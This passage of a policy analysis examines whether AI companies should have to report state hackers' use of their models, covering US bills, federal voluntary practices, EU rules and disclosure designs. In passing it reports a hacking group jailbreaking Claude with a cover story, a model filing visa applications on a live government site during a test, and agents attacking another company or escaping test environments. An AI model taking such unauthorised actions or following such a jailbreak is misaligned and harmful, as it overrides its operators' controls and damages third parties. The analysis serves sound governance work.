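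No federal statute requires an AI company to report that state hackers have used its models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on voluntary sharing. It proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure would exchange information about AI-related threats. Under the plan, agencies would also share known AI vulnerabilities with private companies.

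Companies that voluntarily share data about cyber threats have had unreliable legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from lawsuits when they exchange indicators of compromise and similar data with each other or the government. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and early in 2026 extended it only to 30 September 2026. A company's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to approve sharing when the protection kept coming up for renewal.

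In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Such reviews can show officials that a model is good at hacking, but they take place too early to show who later uses it to hack.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live State Department website during a test, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

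The next day CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, the federal institute for technical standards, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies created channels for developers to report "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. They also ask for reports of near-misses. But an incident does not qualify if its primary cause is an adversary directing the model, which excludes nearly everything state hackers do.

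The task force's remit is wider. According to Hoefer, it includes jailbreaks, which are tricks that users employ to get a model to ignore its safeguards. GTG-1002 used a jailbreak when it told Claude a cover story, so Michael's process could become the first American reporting channel that clearly covers misuse by state hackers. The reports would go to federal officials, and the White House's demand does not have the force of a statute.

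### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The comparison describes the bills' rules on testing, licensing and safety standards, but mentions no duty to report misuse by customers.

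The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to covering ordinary espionage but does not. Developers would have 72 hours to send the Commerce Department a confidential report once they reasonably believed that a critical safety incident had occurred. The bill's definition of such an incident follows California's but is broader in two respects. Stolen weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help with, if the help is not publicly available.

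With cyber weapons added, the definition could still cover hackers who supervised every step, which removes the odd result in California's law. The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, would still exclude most spying. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. From January 2028, Congress and the president would get an anonymised annual summary. Representative Lori Trahan has since issued a revised version of the bill.

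Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That might make models harder to misuse, but approval would come before state hackers could use them.

The SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the three to be extended to customers' misuse, because its sponsors have promised incident reporting and were still asking for comments in November. But they appear to have had other incidents in mind. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but it is hard to call an attack unintended when a hacker ordered it.

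A less prominent bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is more relevant to misuse by state hackers. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted it in June. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about, among other things, capabilities that could materially speed up offensive cyber operations and pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Each report would have to include any known or suspected "threat actor" and any failure of the company's safeguards. The bill would probably have required Anthropic to report GTG-1002, since Claude had found and exploited flaws in real targets.

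The reporting duty, however, depends on what the model can do, not on who is using it. A company that had already reported that its model could run most of an intrusion might argue that the next group of hackers had revealed nothing new. The bill would also keep the reports from the public by exempting them from freedom of information law. It would bar their use in court against the company that filed them, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The department would have to inform congressional leaders, and to do so within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

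Congress could also have weakened existing duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets. Hashim and colleagues report that the three bills now under discussion would leave stronger state laws in place.

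The table compares the rules in force or already enacted with the two bills whose reporting duties are most specific.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Does the public see it? | Would it cover a case like GTG-1002? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is at imminent risk | No; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Almost certainly not |
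| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Same definition as California | State officials | 72 hours in New York | No duty on the company to publish | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident; for signatories, also a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No | Probably, for signatories |
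| Federal agencies' practices, October 2026 (voluntary) | Control incident or near-miss | NIST, NSA and CISA | None that binds | No duty on the company to publish | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill) | Critical safety incident, more broadly defined | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if life is at imminent risk | No; anonymised annual summary to Congress and the president | Probably not |
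| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour, including for hacking | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders | 7 days | No | Probably |

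## Should disclosure be compulsory, and should it be public or confidential?

The argument for requiring AI companies to report misuse by state hackers has three premises: the companies know things that others don't, they have reasons to withhold some of what they know, and other people could use the information to prevent harm. If all three are true, they justify requiring confidential reports to a government. Requiring public disclosure needs a further premise, that outsiders must be able to check what companies and governments do with the information.

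### What only the companies know

Arnold and Llerena argue for mandatory reporting because AI companies know more about the technology than governments do. That gap is plain when state hackers use hosted models.

But hackers can move to open-weight models, whose developers can't see how they are used. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which is funded by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned about developers who train a model on a stronger model's answers and then release it openly. This gives hackers much of the stronger model's ability without its safeguards. In its April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI also predicted that the best hacking abilities would soon spread beyond a few American labs.

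A reporting duty will therefore miss a growing share of state hacking, though it probably won't cause much of the shift. Hackers already know that companies watch for them, and losing an account during an operation is a stronger reason to leave than appearing in a report afterwards.

### Reasons to withhold, and to stop looking

Voluntary reports are selective because publishing some cases helps a company and publishing others hurts it. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Compulsory disclosure would remove that disadvantage.

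Compulsory disclosure could also give companies a reason to look less hard for misuse, because a company can only report what it finds. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They cite evidence that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear the records will be used against them in court. This is a serious problem for a rule on state hackers, because each company decides how much to spend on finding them, and outsiders can't easily tell if it cuts back.

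Lawmakers could require a minimum level of monitoring and have auditors check it, but that is far more intrusive than requiring a report. They could also bar the use of reports in lawsuits, as Representative Moran's bill would. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports had this protection.

Voluntary reporting can work well with strong protections, as it does in aviation. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a system that removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the rail regulator copied the model, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI companies, which compete fiercely and guard technical details, would respond more like the railway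 companies.

### Whether anyone could act on the reports

In *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, Mascellino (2026) quotes Chris Butera, acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity at the US agency CISA, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". CISA can connect incidents that look unrelated and warn likely targets.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reports reduce harm. A 2023 study cited by Wei and Heim found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Some states had exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies there kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. However, the laws may have worked by pushing companies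 to improve their own security. An AI company that reports an attack on somebody else has less to fix, so the effect could be smaller.

Officials could also receive too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that broad definitions make useful reports hard to find, and that an agency able to receive reports may still lack the staff to act on them. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, expect companies facing vague rules to report too much to avoid liability. They cite the CyberTipline, an American channel for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives.

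It would help if a company had to report only when it had good evidence that someone had used its model inside a network they had broken into. Only 54 of the banned accounts that Anthropic's researchers analysed had used Claude to spread through a network. The full number would be higher, but an agency could probably handle it. This rule would also cover criminals, which is an advantage because the company wouldn't have to decide whether a government was involved before it reported.

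### Users' privacy

A company has to read customers' conversations to describe misuse. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, think privacy is rarely an obstacle to transparency about AI, but make an exception for detailed usage data, which a report on hackers relies on. Removing names may not be enough to protect customers' privacy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point to research on identifying people in supposedly anonymous data.

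Innocent users have the most to lose from compulsory reporting. A professional security tester's work can look like an attack, so a hasty report could put the tester in a government file. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring a person to review each case and keeping raw conversations out of the report unless a court orders their release.

### What publication adds

Governments can fail to act on what they know. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. A government might also withhold a report to avoid a diplomatic row, or because its own spies are watching the hackers. If reports stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a government is silent for a good reason or out of neglect.

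Public disclosure also lets outsiders find gaps in a company's account. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies examined the published facts and asked questions that OpenAI's summary hadn't answered. Arnold and Llerena argue that this scrutiny will improve the investigation.

Hackers usually know they have been discovered before a report is published, because the company has already closed their accounts, so publication alerts them less than critics fear. But a report does tell them how much the company saw and which of their servers it knows about. If investigators are still watching those servers, early publication could ruin the investigation. This risk is a good reason to delay a report, but a weak reason to keep it secret permanently.

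Publication can expose detection methods too. If a company reveals that it linked two accounts through a reused email address, the next group won't reuse one. Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing general information about risks and giving advance notice of specific weaknesses to those who can fix them. Companies could likewise describe what the hackers did without revealing how they were detected. But the clues that expose hackers often also identify their government, so readers would have to take the attribution on trust.

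Attribution can also be wrong, especially if a company has only a few days to make it. Hackers can plant false clues, and a mistaken public accusation is hard to withdraw. A law could require companies to publish what happened but let them name a government later, or not at all.

### What security professionals say

Security professionals disagree partly because they want different things from a report. Kevin Beaumont, who criticised Anthropic's first espionage report, wanted indicators of compromise that any defender could use. Doc McConnell, head of policy and compliance at the security firm Finite State, emphasises sharing information privately. According to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), he described the American approach as a bet on voluntary sharing, which lets companies learn from attacks on others before they become targets themselves.

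That bet depends on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat data, and the law's latest extension expires on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

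Large companies have also favoured sharing with selected recipients. In August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter with more than 100 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). OpenAI's letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks AI companies to share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and maintainers of open-source software. It does not ask for public reports or a legal duty. Such a duty would apply to several of the signatories, so its absence from the letter is unsurprising.

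Professionals also disagree about how long indicators stay useful. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked them by how hard they are for attackers to replace, in a diagram known as the pyramid of pain. File fingerprints and server addresses are near the bottom because hackers can change them in minutes, and working habits are at the top. CISA's revised reporting form, which appeared in November 2026, fits this view because it asks victims to describe the attackers' behaviour in the ATT&CK catalogue's terms.

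Old indicators are still useful for finding past breaches. Blocking a server address that the hackers abandoned in March won't stop an attack in June, but a firm that keeps its records can search them in June for that address and learn that it lost files in March. This matters more with spies than with most criminals, because spies try to leave no other sign.

### Protected sharing between AI companies

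The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies share information candidly only if they trust that it won't lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Its six members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities, and members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum reports that sharing in the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies.

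The agreement would let Anthropic tell OpenAI how GTG-1002 tricked Claude, so that OpenAI could block the same trick. It would do less for the victims, because it defines threats as attempts to gain access to AI models or manipulate them, not as attacks on banks or ministries, and only the six members receive the information. Meserole told Congress that the Forum hopes to build on existing channels with government and wants clearer rules on antitrust and on when the public could obtain what companies share. The Forum also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report. A law could avoid this by basing the duty on what a company knows, regardless of how it learned it.

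### The free-speech limit in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Bommasani and colleagues advise that a disclosure rule is more likely to survive a court challenge if it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and does not unduly burden companies.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that X was likely to win its challenge to a state transparency law. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and the attorney general had to publish the reports. X argued that this forced it to take positions on controversial subjects. The court did not treat the reports as ordinary commercial speech, so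 it applied a very demanding test. The law probably failed that test because California could have required less, for example by asking companies only whether they moderated a category, not how they defined it.

A duty to report dates, hacking methods and server addresses looks much safer than a duty to name the responsible government, because those details are facts, whereas attribution is a judgement on a politically charged question. Reporting confidentially to an agency might also help, though a company could still object that the state was forcing it to speak.

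### Two models from cybersecurity

American law already offers a confidential model and a public one. After the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, Congress decided in 2022 to stop relying on voluntary reports, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

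The duty isn't in force yet. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. According to Mascellino, it was still pending there on 10 November. Many commenters had asked for a narrower and less burdensome rule.

The Securities and Exchange Commission chose public disclosure in 2023. As adopted, its rule requires a listed company to publish the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident would matter to investors. The US attorney general can delay publication, at first for up to 30 days, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company need not publish technical details that would hamper its response, so other potential victims may learn little they can use.

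Both rules bind the victim and not the maker of a tool the hackers used. A federal AI task force also considered reporting by victims on 12 November, when it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A water company may know that someone broke in but not that the intruder used Claude, while Anthropic may see the attack but not know which water company it hit. An agency that received both reports could match them. This is the best reason to add AI companies to the reporting system, even though 22 federal agencies already had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, according to a 2023 Department of Homeland Security report cited by Wei and Heim.

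### The main proposals

Researchers have proposed several reporting systems for AI, mostly for accidents or dangerous capabilities. Sidhu and colleagues summarise two that standardise what a report contains. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has published a common reporting framework. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, has set out components for a mandatory regime, including the type of incident, the harm, technical data, those affected and the context.

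| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Is it published? | Would it cover state hackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it | Yes, if they cause a listed harm |
| CSET components | The same kinds of harm, and near misses | The authority that runs the regime | Depends on the regime | Yes, including some failed attacks |
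| Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (O'Brien and colleagues) | A dangerous capability | A government coordinator, who alerts defenders | After defenders have had time to respond | Only if the case reveals such a capability |
| Institute for Law and AI (Arnold and Llerena) | Information likely to change official or public understanding of risk | Government, which shares it with those who can act | Where appropriate | Novel cases; perhaps not routine ones |

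The OECD's definition suits espionage well because its listed harms include breaches of intellectual property law. If a group used Claude to steal a drone maker's designs, the theft would probably meet the definition, which doesn't require proof of a billion dollars in damage.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government in 2024 to build up its technology department's ability to monitor and investigate AI incidents. It said ministers needed to know about malicious use, among other things. But it suggested starting with incidents in the government's own use of AI, which would leave out misuse by foreign hackers.

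O'Brien and colleagues based their design on the way researchers disclose software flaws. A company tells the coordinator, defenders prepare, and the public hears later. That order would also work well for disclosing misuse by state hackers, but the discovery of a new capability is the wrong trigger for those reports, because an espionage campaign that uses a familiar technique could do great harm without revealing any new capability.

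Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and a fuller report once the emergency is over. Wei and Heim also favour phased reports for severe incidents. In the industries they studied, however, few reporting systems both teach lessons and punish carelessness, because the threat of punishment discourages candour. Wei and Heim excluded attacks on AI systems from their study and noted that sharing information about misuse carries its own risks, so their findings apply to state hackers only by analogy.

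Disclosure laws can also miss campaigns made up of many small thefts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison which found that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act adds together related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Spies who stole a little from each of thirty companies could therefore stay under it indefinitely.

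### One case under three designs

Suppose an AI company discovers on 1 March that hackers have used its model to break into engineering firms. From its logs, it identifies three victims and the address of a server where the hackers collected stolen files. The hackers also stole files from a fourth firm, whose name isn't in the logs. The company suspects a foreign intelligence service. On 3 March it bans the accounts and warns the three firms.

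One possible law requires publication within four days. Another requires a confidential report within 72 hours and publication after 90 days. A third requires only totals, published every six months.

| | Prompt publication | Confidential report, published later | Periodic totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Full account on 5 March | Full account by 4 March | A number in July |
| The fourth firm | Can find the server address in its records from 5 March | A warning within days if the agency traces it; otherwise the address in June | Nothing |
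| The hackers | Learn on 5 March what the company knows | Learn it in June | Learn only that they lost their accounts |
| The public | An early account with an uncertain attribution | A fuller account in June | A number in July |

Prompt publication helps the fourth firm only if someone there reads the report and knows how to search the firm's records, and a small engineering company may have nobody who does. With prompt publication, investigators also lose the chance to watch the server, because the hackers will probably abandon it the same day.

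The confidential report works better if the agency is competent. The agency could compare the server address with reports from other victims, find the fourth firm and call it. If the agency does nothing, the firm finds out three months late. But the June publication would show that officials had known since March, which nobody would otherwise learn, and fear of that embarrassment might make them act sooner.

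Publishing the total number of misuse cases would not help victims. Totals could show whether misuse is growing, but like today's figures for banned accounts, they could also rise because companies gained customers or enforced their rules more strictly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the growing use of self-driving cars by dividing incidents by miles driven, but hacking has no obvious equivalent measure. To make the totals meaningful, companies would at least have to publish how many people they had looking for hackers.
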